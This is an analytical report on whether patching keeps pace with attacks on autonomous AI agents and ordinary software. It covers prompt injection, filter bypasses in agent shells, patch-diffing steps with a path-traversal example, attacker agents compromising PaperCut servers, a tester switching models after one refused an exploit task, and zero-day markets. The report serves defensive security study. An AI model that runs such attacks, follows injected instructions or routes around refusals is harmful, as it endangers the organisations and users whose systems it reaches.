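# Can Patching After Deployment Keep Pace with Attacks on Autonomous Agents?

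## Autonomous agents, their flaws and what a patch is

An autonomous agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions with little or no human approval of each one. When asked to plan a trip or repair a program, it may search the web, read files, run commands and send messages before it reports back. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used a similar definition in January 2026, when it asked companies and researchers for evidence on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

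Like other software, agents contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a system do what its owner forbids. The usual remedy is a patch, a change made after release to remove or block a vulnerability. A patch protects people only if it reaches the affected systems before attackers have used the flaw to do serious damage. Whether an agent can be patched in time depends first on where the flaw lies, because that determines who can repair it and how.

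### The layers of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) traces how an agent handles a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The request goes to the agent framework, the ordinary software that runs the model's tools, stores its memory and holds its credentials. The framework combines its standing instructions, remembered facts such as the user's location, descriptions of the available tools, and the request into one long text. The model responds to this text with a structured call to a tool, such as a weather service. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the extended text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the framework reaches its step limit.

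Trusted and untrusted material therefore sit in the same text, as Pirch and colleagues found in all four agents they examined. This mixing makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. In a jailbreak, the user's own input makes a model break the rules its developer set.

| Layer | What a flaw looks like | Who can fix it | What the fix consists of |
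|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model follows a hidden instruction in a web page | The model's developer | Further training, or a replacement model |
| Instructions and filters | A filter lets a destructive command through | The agent's developer, or the user who wrote the rules | New wording, or a redesigned filter |
| Agent framework | A login check is missing | The framework's maintainers | Changed code in a new version |
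| Connected tools | An add-on from a third party steals data | The add-on's author, or the marketplace that offers it | A new version, or removal |
| Host machine | The agent can read files that have nothing to do with its task | The operating system's maker, or whoever runs the machine | A system update, or tighter settings |
| Credentials | An attacker has copied a key, or the key opens more than the task needs | The account's owner and the service that issued the key | Cancelling the key and issuing a narrower one |

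Once a fix is written, who installs it depends on where the agent runs. A hosted agent runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can update it for every user at once, while users of a self-hosted agent run it on their machines and must install each fix themselves. The best-known self-hosted agent is OpenClaw, an open-source project released in November 2025. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 it had accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

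Many installations are split between the user's machine and a developer's servers. For example, a user may run OpenClaw at home with a model hosted by its developer. The developer can replace the model overnight, but a vulnerability in the framework stays open until the user updates it. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) describes the same split in discussing identity verification, where a company that serves a model over the internet cannot vouch for the framework and tools that somebody else builds around it. It follows that the company cannot repair them either.

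Fixes in the instructions and filters are quick to write and often weak. Pirch and colleagues note that written security instructions only guide the model, and that text arriving later can override them. A filter is a program that enforces a rule, but it may check the wrong thing. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI got past the command filters of ten of the eleven agents it surveyed. Those filters inspected the text of a command, but the shell, the program that runs commands, rewrites that text before running it. Adding one more forbidden phrase would not repair such a filter. The one agent that blocked every attempt evaluated commands in several parts.

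Attacks also cross layers. A hidden instruction may steer the model into issuing a command that gets past the filter and steals a key. A fix at any one of these points can stop the attack while leaving the other flaws in place. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 13 types of vulnerability by the component in which each arises and marks the attacks that spread between layers. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) divides the layers differently and treats stored memory as a separate layer, which makes sense for an agent that retains what it has read between sessions.

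There is some evidence that software flaws are harder to repair when a model's action triggers them. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) separates these flaws from conventional flaws in AI software. It tested 20 pairings of an agent with a model on repairing both kinds, and the model-triggered flaws were consistently harder to fix and cost more. The repairers were AI systems, so the result may not apply to human maintainers.

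### The life of a vulnerability

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), a study of break-ins to ordinary software, is an early and still useful account of how vulnerabilities age. The life cycle it describes, with small changes to suit patching, is as follows.

1. Somebody introduces the flaw, usually by accident. In a model, training can produce a flaw that nobody wrote.
2. Somebody finds it. The finder may be friendly or hostile, and may never tell anyone.
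3. The finder discloses it, either privately to the maker or to the public.
4. Attackers exploit it. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability.
5. The maker releases a fix.
6. The people who run affected systems install the fix.

Vulnerabilities are always introduced, discovered and disclosed in that order, but attackers can exploit them at almost any point after discovery. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is publicly available. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, describes a recent one in MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical images. In that case agents attacked ordinary software, and evidence about such attacks does not automatically apply to attacks on agents.

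Arbaugh and colleagues also included "scripting", when somebody packages an attack so that people with little skill can run it. This step mattered a good deal. They studied the three vulnerabilities that appeared most often between 1996 and 1999 in the incident records of the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for security reports. One was in phf, a small directory program that came with common web servers. Its discoverer published the details on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining how to fix it followed within weeks. The first known script appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply only in August and continued until November 1998.

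In all three cases a patch existed at least a month before the reported intrusions, and the study concluded that timely installation would have prevented almost all of them. It acknowledges that its records are limited because victims chose whether to report and skilled intruders cover their tracks. It also concedes that the preventable intrusions were probably mostly nuisance attacks, and that more sophisticated attackers would likely have succeeded anyway. The study is therefore good evidence that people installed fixes late, but much weaker evidence about how much serious harm prompt installation would have prevented.

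Installing a patch belongs to their second cycle, which describes the state of the machine rather than of the vulnerability. A machine is "hardened" when it has every security fix, "vulnerable" when it lacks one and "compromised" once an attacker has got in. A patch moves a machine from vulnerable to hardened. It does not remove an intruder, and on an agent it does not cancel a copied key or delete instructions that an attacker has written into a memory file. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recognises the general problem. Under a directive it announced on 10 June (CISA, 2026), federal agencies must in certain cases check whether an adversary compromised a system before it was patched.

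Three public labels recur in the data on all this:

- A CVE identifier (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a unique public name for one known vulnerability.
- A severity score, usually on the ten-point scale called CVSS, rates how bad a vulnerability could be if somebody used it.
- The KEV catalog is CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* says that a vulnerability must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update, to enter the catalog. Failed attempts count as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a demonstration do not. An entry is therefore evidence of an attack, but not necessarily of harm. The conditions also favor ordinary software. A model's general susceptibility to prompt injection has no single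 identifier and no update that removes it, so the catalog will miss most attacks that rely on it.

Federal patching rules now give more weight to exploitation than to severity. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, describes the June directive as a move away from CVSS scores. The directive's criteria are whether a system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control a successful attack gives them. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* gives the shortened deadline as three days. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported such a case on Tuesday 27 October, involving PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear when agencies got their deadline.

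When no patch exists yet, the operator may have a workaround, which is a manual change that protects the system in the meantime. For example, the operator could disconnect a faulty tool from an agent. CISA recommends switching to the official patch once it is available.

### Exposure and keeping pace

The exposure window is the period in which attackers can use a flaw on a system that has not yet been fixed. The idea comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Linux Today's *Closing the Window of Exposure*, an excerpt from Schneier's essay, describes the window as lasting until the user installs a patch, so releasing one is not enough to close it.

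Arbaugh and colleagues also describe a flaw in a mail server program from the University of Washington. David Sacerdote of the firm Secure Networks disclosed it on 2 March 1997 and supplied a fix with the announcement. The first known script for exploiting the flaw appeared on 1 May. Counting from disclosure, an administrator who installed the fix on 1 April would have had an exposure window of 30 days, which ended before the script appeared. One who waited until 1 August would have had a window of 152 days, and anyone with the script could have broken in during the last 92. Both windows would be longer if someone had found the flaw earlier and kept it secret.

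Patching keeps pace when fixes are in place on affected systems before most of the serious harm is done. This standard allows for some exposure, which no system that relies on patches can avoid. The administrator who waited 30 days was exposed but quite possibly lost nothing. Whether patching keeps pace depends on how much damage occurs while systems are exposed and how much of it is irreversible, meaning that no later fix, restoration or payment returns things to their earlier state within a useful time. The length of exposure alone does not determine this, since attackers may ignore a flaw for a year or do most of their damage within an hour of learning about it.

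### Evidence from ordinary software

Most measurements of attack and repair concern ordinary software. They are relevant to agents because much of an agent is ordinary software. The framework, the tools and the host machine have the same kinds of bugs as other programs, and their maintainers fix them in the same way. NIST's request gives flaws in login mechanisms and memory management as examples of this overlap. Ordinary software also has decades of records, whereas OpenClaw has existed for about a year.

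Respondents to NIST mostly accepted the connection. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that established cybersecurity practices remain relevant to agents but need adapting. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 of the comments and found that the most common position was to extend existing security frameworks rather than build a new regime. Many of the commenters were companies and trade associations with their own reasons to prefer familiar rules, and agreement about principles does not show how fast anyone patches.

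The comparison with conventional software is weakest for the model itself. Hayum and colleagues write that a programmer can trace a conventional bug to particular lines of code, change them and test the result. A flaw in a model is spread across billions of learned parameters, and they write that even retraining gives no firm assurance that it has gone. NIST asked specifically how patching an agent differs from patching other software. Figures for the release and installation of code fixes are of little use for judging fixes to the model.

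An agent also reads, decides and acts without waiting for a person, so an attacker who takes control of one may need far less time to do damage than the intruders of the 1990s did. But a provider can update a hosted agent for all its users in one step, so the long installation delays in the older records may overstate how long those updates take to install.

Agents also tend to hold broad permissions. An OpenClaw-style agent needs its user's files, account credentials and keys to outside services to be useful, so an attacker who compromises it can reach much more than one who breaks into a single-purpose program. Hayum and colleagues point out that two agents built on the same model can carry radically different risks depending on their permissions. An agent that can only read data is less dangerous than one that can change systems, but counts of vulnerabilities or intrusions don't reflect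 this difference. Incident records may also leave out some of the harm entirely. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

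## How quickly a disclosed flaw is turned into an attack

Attackers can study any patch they can download. The backup-software company Veeam warns its customers that once it discloses a vulnerability and its patch, attackers will probably reverse-engineer the patch to learn how to attack unpatched systems. Nearly all the evidence on how long this takes comes from attacks on ordinary software rather than on autonomous agents. In the best-documented recent case, agents carried out the attack, but their targets were print servers.

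### From a patch to a working exploit

A simple flaw in Cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, shows what an attacker can learn from a fix. A server built on the library can let visitors request files from one folder by path. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so the server must strip them out to stop visitors from reading private files elsewhere. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, the library stripped out the dots before decoding the path. A visitor who wrote each slash as its web code, "%2f", could get the dots through the first step, and decoding then turned them back into a working instruction.

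An attacker who starts from a fix has five things to do:

1. Compare the old and new code. For an open-source program, the project's public history shows every changed line. For a commercial product, the attacker unpacks both versions and compares the contents.
2. Locate the flaw. A release may contain many unrelated changes, and the attacker must find the one that matters and work out what the old code allowed. An advisory helps by naming the affected component. The release notice for the OCaml fix, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released*, explains that the library now decodes the path before it removes the dots, which is enough to give away the old mistake.
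3. Build a test system. The attacker installs the vulnerable version on a private machine, where failed attempts alert nobody.
4. Write the exploit. For Cohttp this is a single web request. For a flaw in how a program handles memory, it can be weeks of work.
5. Find targets. The attacker scans the internet, or searches a commercial index of internet-connected machines, for systems that run the product and still lack the fix.

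AI has reduced the effort needed for most of this. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes much the same sequence and considers that AI has made understanding a flaw dramatically easier. AI may reduce the effort of finding targets by as much. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who watched an agent do in minutes what they judged to be hundreds of hours of targeting analysis. That attacker relied on exploit code that other people had published, so the case doesn't show whether AI makes exploits easier to write.

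### PaperCut: four hours from an empty folder to a break-in

On 31 August 2026 an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, set agents to work on two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. PaperCut had published its advisory four days earlier, on 27 August. GreyNoise, a security firm that runs decoy servers to observe attackers, reconstructed the day of the attack almost minute by minute. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's agent framework, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

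| Time on 31 August (UTC) | What the attacker's agents did |
|---|---|
| 14:44 | Opened an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the versions from before and after the fix |
| 15:18 | Produced a first list of suspected targets |
| 15:54 | Compared the two versions, developed exploits and tried them on patched and unpatched servers in Africa |
| 16:09 | Built a tool that checks many servers at once, which picked out 462 as possibly vulnerable |
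| 16:35 | Built a private lab with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
| 18:39 | Ran commands on a first real victim's server, in Australia |

The sequence took just under four hours. The full campaign began the next morning, when the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

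Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the same campaign from the attacker's own files, which the attacker had left in a folder open to the internet. One PaperCut flaw let a visitor change the server's settings without logging in, and the other let the attacker run code through a database setting. The files include progress notes that a later session could use to resume the work, and one note records that the user had interrupted a long scan. GreyNoise's timeline also includes a request for the attacker's permission to continue. So a person was supervising the agents but left most of the steps to them.

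The files give the most detail about failed attacks. On 1 September the agents passed 517 servers to the attack program, and they later sorted 291 failures by cause. On 161 servers the exploit reached its last stage but the expected output never appeared. On 60 the attacker's commands ran but could not create an administrator account, and 56 rejected the changed setting. The agents then built new target lists for particular causes of failure, and the retry program allowed up to 100 rounds. A human attacker might well have abandoned the difficult servers because this work is tedious. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced human effort here and that the technique was not new.

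GreyNoise found that the attacker gained full control of the Windows network at only 12 of the victim organisations. This was partly because the attacker had not yet followed up many of the break-ins. A web application firewall, a filter that sits in front of a server, blocked the attack on at least one target.

If the fix came out with the advisory, an organisation that installed it within three days was protected from this campaign before the agents started. One that allowed itself seven days could have been broken into before its deadline, because the last recorded break-in came on the sixth day.

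### What the averages measure

This attacker's time to exploit, the usual measure, was four days from the advisory. Building and using the exploit took four hours. GreyNoise had seen the same internet address attack other companies' products since July, so the attacker may have been busy with other targets. Time to exploit is a poor guide to how long exploits take to build, because it includes any period before an attacker takes an interest in a flaw.

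The best-known averages for time to exploit come from Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018, −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025. Between 2018 and 2024, Mandiant's figure fell to 44 days, then 32, then 5 in 2023.

Accounts of these figures differ on whether they count from disclosure or from the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains the −7 as exploitation before a patch is released, and so does Help Net Security, which would make day zero the day the patch came out. Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, also takes the figure to mean that exploitation before a patch happens "routinely", but a mean cannot establish that, as an invented sample shows.

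Suppose investigators know of ten exploited flaws. Attackers first used eight of them 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 18 days after the patch. They used the other two 60 and 70 days before it. The mean time to exploit is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 10 + 14 + 18 − 60 − 70) ÷ 10 = −7 days.

In eight of the ten cases the attack came after the patch, and the median time from patch to attack is 4 days. The mean is −7 days, but it would be 7.5 without the two zero-days. If investigators found that the attack they had dated to 60 days before the patch really began 160 days before it, the mean would fall to −17, although defenders would have no less time to install patches.

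A share is easier to interpret than a mean here. The security firm VulnCheck estimates that for about 29% of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, the first known attack came on or before the day the CVE identifier was published. For the rest, it came later. The CVE identifier and the patch may be published on different days, so VulnCheck's figure and Google's do not measure quite the same thing.

Both statistics also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked. A mean of −7 days therefore does not describe what will happen to the next vulnerability a vendor announces. If each year's figure covers flaws disclosed in that year, the averages also make attacks in recent years look faster than they were, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 and first attacked in 2027 cannot yet count toward the 2025 average.

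Time to exploit also records only the first known attack, and many victims come later. According to Help Net Security, the three vulnerabilities that attackers used most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days. At least two groups used one of them, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server, before the patch, and three more used it afterwards. The flaw's time to exploit is negative, but prompt patching would still have kept out the three later groups.

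### PHP2Shell: attempts before disclosure

The PHP flaws that CISA gave agencies three days to fix in October 2026 show how much the measured time to attack depends on what counts as an attack. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz found them in August with help from an OpenAI project. Public disclosure and the patches were due on 21 October, but somebody leaked details on the Hacker News forum on 20 October, before the patches were ready.

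At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws already. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that MadPot, the company's network of decoy servers, recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. The attempt came through a commercial anonymising service, and Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Several more exploits reached the decoys about 12 hours before the planned disclosure, varied enough to suggest more than one attacker. Amazon could not tell whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real server.

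AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes an earlier case in which MadPot caught attempts on a flaw in Citrix's networking products before its disclosure. For PHP2Shell, however, the figure of −4 days rests on a single attempt. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers a much smaller set of decoys, which in the six weeks before 20 October received no requests using the PHP feature that both flaws depend on. A small network could easily miss one careful attacker, so this result does not contradict Amazon's, but it suggests that use before the leak was rare.

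Attempted attacks multiplied as soon as the patches were out. Poireault quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, who counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and soon millions. Successful attacks were much harder to find. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that by 22 October the security company Defiant had confirmed no compromises among the more than five million WordPress sites it protects.

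The gap is probably due to the PHP flaw being harder to exploit than PaperCut's flaws. According to OffSeq, an attacker has to make PHP run out of memory at a precise moment and arrange the contents of that memory so that PHP later runs something the attacker has chosen. An exploit that works on one server may fail on another with different settings.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoys set up to make the attack easy. It also reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard configurations, and that Unit 42 had withdrawn an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. On 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*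 (2026) listed 209,276 attempts on the firm's decoys and two successes, both from one address. The same day, Corvin (2026) reported real victims, including 24 compromised firewalls, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

The time to exploit for the same two flaws therefore ranges from −4 to 7 days:

| Event taken as the first exploitation | Date | Time from the patch |
|---|---|---|
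| First attempt on an Amazon decoy | 17 October | −4 days |
| Several exploits reach Amazon's decoys | 21 October, about 02:00 | about −12 hours |
| SC Media UK reports working break-ins on easy decoys | 26 October | 5 days at most |
| First success on a GreyNoise decoy | 28 October | 7 days |
| Corvin reports real victims | 28 October | 7 days at most |

CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, so by its standard the answer is −4 days. The later rows are more relevant to whether patches arrive before serious harm.

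Riley reports that Amazon takes a stricter view, arguing that deadlines of seven or 30 days for patching critical flaws in internet-facing systems assume a delay that attackers no longer allow, and that organisations should count in hours. This is a reasonable precaution, since nobody could know on 21 October how soon a reliable exploit would appear. Moses's team had also seen attempts to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. But these observations are only of attempts, and the PHP record does not show that administrators who took two or three days to patch were generally harmed by the delay. The PaperCut campaign is better evidence for a deadline shorter than a week.

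### When a rumour is enough

An attacker may not need a finished patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, described such a case in August 2026, apparently the Cohttp flaw. OSV's timeline lists a private report on 11 August and a publicly visible proposed fix on 14 August. Open-source projects commonly discuss a fix in the open before releasing it, and Madhavapeddy would normally have expected a release within a week or two. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes his account that within about ten minutes his website was receiving requests that tried the disguised-slash trick.

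In a test quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), Madhavapeddy's own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". According to Willison, Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, and Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. One developer's safeguards evidently do little to stop an attacker who can change models.

Madhavapeddy takes the requests as a sign that automated programs watch public code for fixes. The timing makes that plausible, but attackers constantly scan the internet for flaws of this general type, so the timing could be a coincidence. The test involved one flaw and one tester, who already knew that the flaw was real and could recognise the right answer. An attacker working from rumours would also spend time on false ones. A proper test would give agents many hints, some false, and measure how often they found a working exploit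 and how much it cost.

Even so, the result matters for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and maintainers keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. This practice assumes that a partial leak is of little use to an attacker. If a vague description is enough to build an exploit, the exposure window can open as soon as someone outside the group hears about the flaw, before the disclosure or patch date that analysts count from. The PHP case of 20 October is consistent with this, since several attackers had exploits, though perhaps not working ones, by early the next morning.

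### How much of the change is due to AI

The averages fell too early for agents to be the main cause. Mandiant's mean was 5 days for 2023, inside the seven-day deadline that Amazon now considers too slow, and below zero for 2024. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider even 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. The PaperCut campaign ran from 31 August to 2 September 2026, after the years these averages cover.

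Faster patch analysis also cannot make the time to exploit negative, because an exploit built by comparing two versions cannot exist before the newer version does. If AI reduced that work to seconds, the time to exploit for those flaws would fall close to zero. A negative mean has to come from attacks made without the released patch, mostly zero-days, and Kutscher points to their growing use. AI could contribute to such attacks by finding unknown flaws or by working from leaks and rumours. An AI model did help to show that the old PHP bugs were exploitable, though defenders were using it.

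Since then, AI has mainly changed how many attacks one person can run and how valuable a target must be to justify the effort. Almost half of the compromised PaperCut servers, 204 of 440, belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies. GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut, which is probably right, but agents also make it practical to attack such victims one after another and return to the ones that resisted. Other attackers are using agents too. According to Moses, Amazon's decoys captured traffic between 3 October and 5 November 2026 from agents that attackers were running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security. It is less certain how much faster agents are than people, because nobody has a similar campaign by skilled humans to compare with the four hours at PaperCut.

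PentesterLab still believes that defenders have the edge, because maintainers can use AI to understand reports and ship fixes every week, while attackers must rebuild their exploits and look for systems that have not updated. Maintainers may have that edge over attackers, but it would not have helped the PaperCut victims, who had not installed a fix their supplier released before the agents began work. Such delays in installing fixes are common.

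An agent's risk from patch comparison depends on where it runs. OpenClaw and many other agent frameworks are open source, so an attacker can read a fix as soon as a developer proposes it in public, while every self-hosted copy is still vulnerable. Attackers have already exploited disclosed flaws in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents. The provider of a hosted agent can change the code on its own servers without publishing either version, so attackers cannot compare them.

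## Zero-day markets and attacks that come before any fix

Attackers who have no patch to compare may still find a flaw themselves or buy one from someone else who found it. Until the maker learns of the flaw, no fix exists, so a customer who installs every update the day it appears is as exposed as anyone else. How much patching can achieve therefore depends partly on how many such flaws attackers hold and how long the flaws stay secret. Nearly all the evidence on this concerns ordinary software rather than autonomous agents.

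### Selling an unknown flaw

Someone who finds a flaw and wants to sell it often builds an exploit and offers that to a broker, who resells it to a government agency or to a company that makes spyware for governments. According to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), such an exploit is valuable because the supplier and the customer assume that nobody else knows about it. Once the software's maker releases a fix, the exploit works only on systems that haven't installed it.

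Customers generally cannot inspect an exploit before they buy it, as d'Antoine notes, and a seller who has been paid in full could sell it again. Paying in instalments helps with both problems. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation whose entries need checking, lists an Adobe Flash exploit that the spyware company Hacking Team bought in 2013 for $45,000, paying half first and the rest in two monthly instalments.

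US court papers give a closer view of such deals. Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, a company that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* gives the terms of three contracts:

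- In April 2022, about $240,000 for a first exploit, with further payments once the broker had confirmed that it worked and if Williams kept it up to date.
- In December 2023, $2 million for a single tool.
- In June 2025, $500,000, of which $300,000 was due first and the rest in two payments of $100,000. Williams confessed to the FBI before the last one fell due.

Later payments generally depended on the code continuing to work, which gave Williams a reason to keep the flaws secret. A patch does not always end such an arrangement, because sellers sometimes find a way around the fix. In one contract, Williams agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

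Exclusivity is hard to enforce. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, and the US Treasury says that Operation Zero passed the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. As more people hold an exploit, it becomes more likely that one of their attacks will expose the flaw. A US court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison in February 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

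### Bounties, brokers and criminal forums

| Where the finder takes the flaw | Who pays | What happens to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | The software's maker | The maker fixes it |
| Broker | Governments and spyware companies, through the broker | The buyers keep it secret for as long as they can |
| Criminal forum | Other criminals | The buyers use it, often against many victims |

The court papers call Operation Zero's advertised price a "public bug bounty", a name that can mislead because the broker's customers want the flaw left unfixed.

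Criminal forums are the least trustworthy of these markets, though they are the easiest to observe. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of exploit adverts from January to October 2026. Some deals closed in under six hours. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress for 15%, mostly through third-party add-ons.

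BI.ZONE offers no independent confirmation that the exploits work, and only a quarter of the adverts claimed that the exploit worked on current versions of the software. One seller offered a tool to stop Microsoft's antivirus program from receiving updates while the program still appears healthy. If the tool works as advertised, its victims would believe they were up to date.

### Advertised prices and confirmed sales

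The large sums in news reports are mostly what brokers say they will pay, and the compilation concludes that they actually pay far less. It contrasts Operation Zero's $20 million offer with the $1.3 million that Williams is known to have received, or about $160,000 for each of the eight components.

The comparison is weak because the $1.3 million covers only the upfront payments listed in the court papers. Williams stood to receive more than $4 million in total under his contracts, or about $500,000 per component. Brokers also reserve their highest prices for complete attacks on phones, and Williams was selling components. The $2 million contract signed in December 2023 did match a price that Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier, though the papers don't show that Williams ever collected the full amount.

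Williams's prices may also be unrepresentative, because a thief has no development costs to recover and cannot easily seek competing offers. Williams admitted that the thefts cost Trenchant $35 million, many times the amount he was promised in the contracts, although Zero Day could not establish how that figure was calculated.

### Zero-days found in use

Google publishes the best-known count of zero-days that attackers have used. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. They think the total is stabilising at 60 to 100 a year. Of the 2025 flaws, 43 (48%) were in business products, the highest share so far. About half of those were in security and networking products, which sit at the edge of a company's network and often cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder.

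Google could attribute 42 of the 90. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Likely user | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors | 18 |
| State-sponsored espionage groups | 15 |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 |

Spyware vendors came ahead of state espionage groups for the first time. But Clement Lecigne, a Google engineer, told The Record that most of these vendors sell primarily to nation-states, so governments may have been behind as many as 33 of the 42 cases. For most organisations, the nine criminal cases are probably the more pressing threat. There were ten such cases in 2023 and five in 2024, so the number shows no clear trend.

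These counts include only flaws that somebody caught, so the totals are lower when attackers are careful. Attacks that need several flaws, which are increasingly common on phones, raise the totals. The counts also don't measure the number of victims, since a zero-day may be used to spy on a single person or can affect hundreds of companies.

Patching could not prevent the first attacks on Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program that companies use to run their operations. Charrier and colleagues found that attackers were exploiting one or two unknown flaws in it by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available, and that suspicious activity went back to 10 July. In late September, executives at numerous organisations began receiving emails from extortionists who claimed to have stolen their data. If a company's data was stolen in August, installing the patch promptly once it was released would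 not have made that data secret again.

The available figures for 2026 combine zero-days with other exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into working attacks "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

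If Google used the same criteria for both of its 2025 totals, 90 of the 127 exploited flaws (about 71%) were zero-days. VulnCheck's comparable estimate was 29%. The two firms probably collect different kinds of cases, and the share of exploited flaws that timely patching could have blocked remains very uncertain.

### How long zero-days last

The most detailed study of how long flaws stay secret is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It describes a sample of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They came from a private research group, which the study calls BUSBY and uses as a stand-in for a government's hackers.

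One group took a median of 22 days to build an exploit once it had a usable flaw, according to RAND's release *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). An average of 6.9 years passed between the flaws' private discovery and their public disclosure. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed undisclosed for more than nine and a half years.

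The study also estimated how often outsiders found the same flaws. It divided the 14 years into intervals and, at the end of each, calculated what share of the flaws the group held had been found and disclosed by others. It then removed those flaws before moving on to the next interval. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. With the whole 14 years as a single interval, the share was 40%.

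The average life and the yearly rediscovery rate do not fit together neatly. If every flaw faced the same constant risk of disclosure, an average life of 6.9 years would imply that about 13.5% became public each year:

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 0.135

That is more than twice 5.7%. The gap may be partly because the yearly figure includes flaws the group acquired partway through a year, which had less time to become public. The yearly figure is also a median across years, so it gives little weight to years in which many flaws became public. The true yearly risk was probably somewhat above 5.7%.

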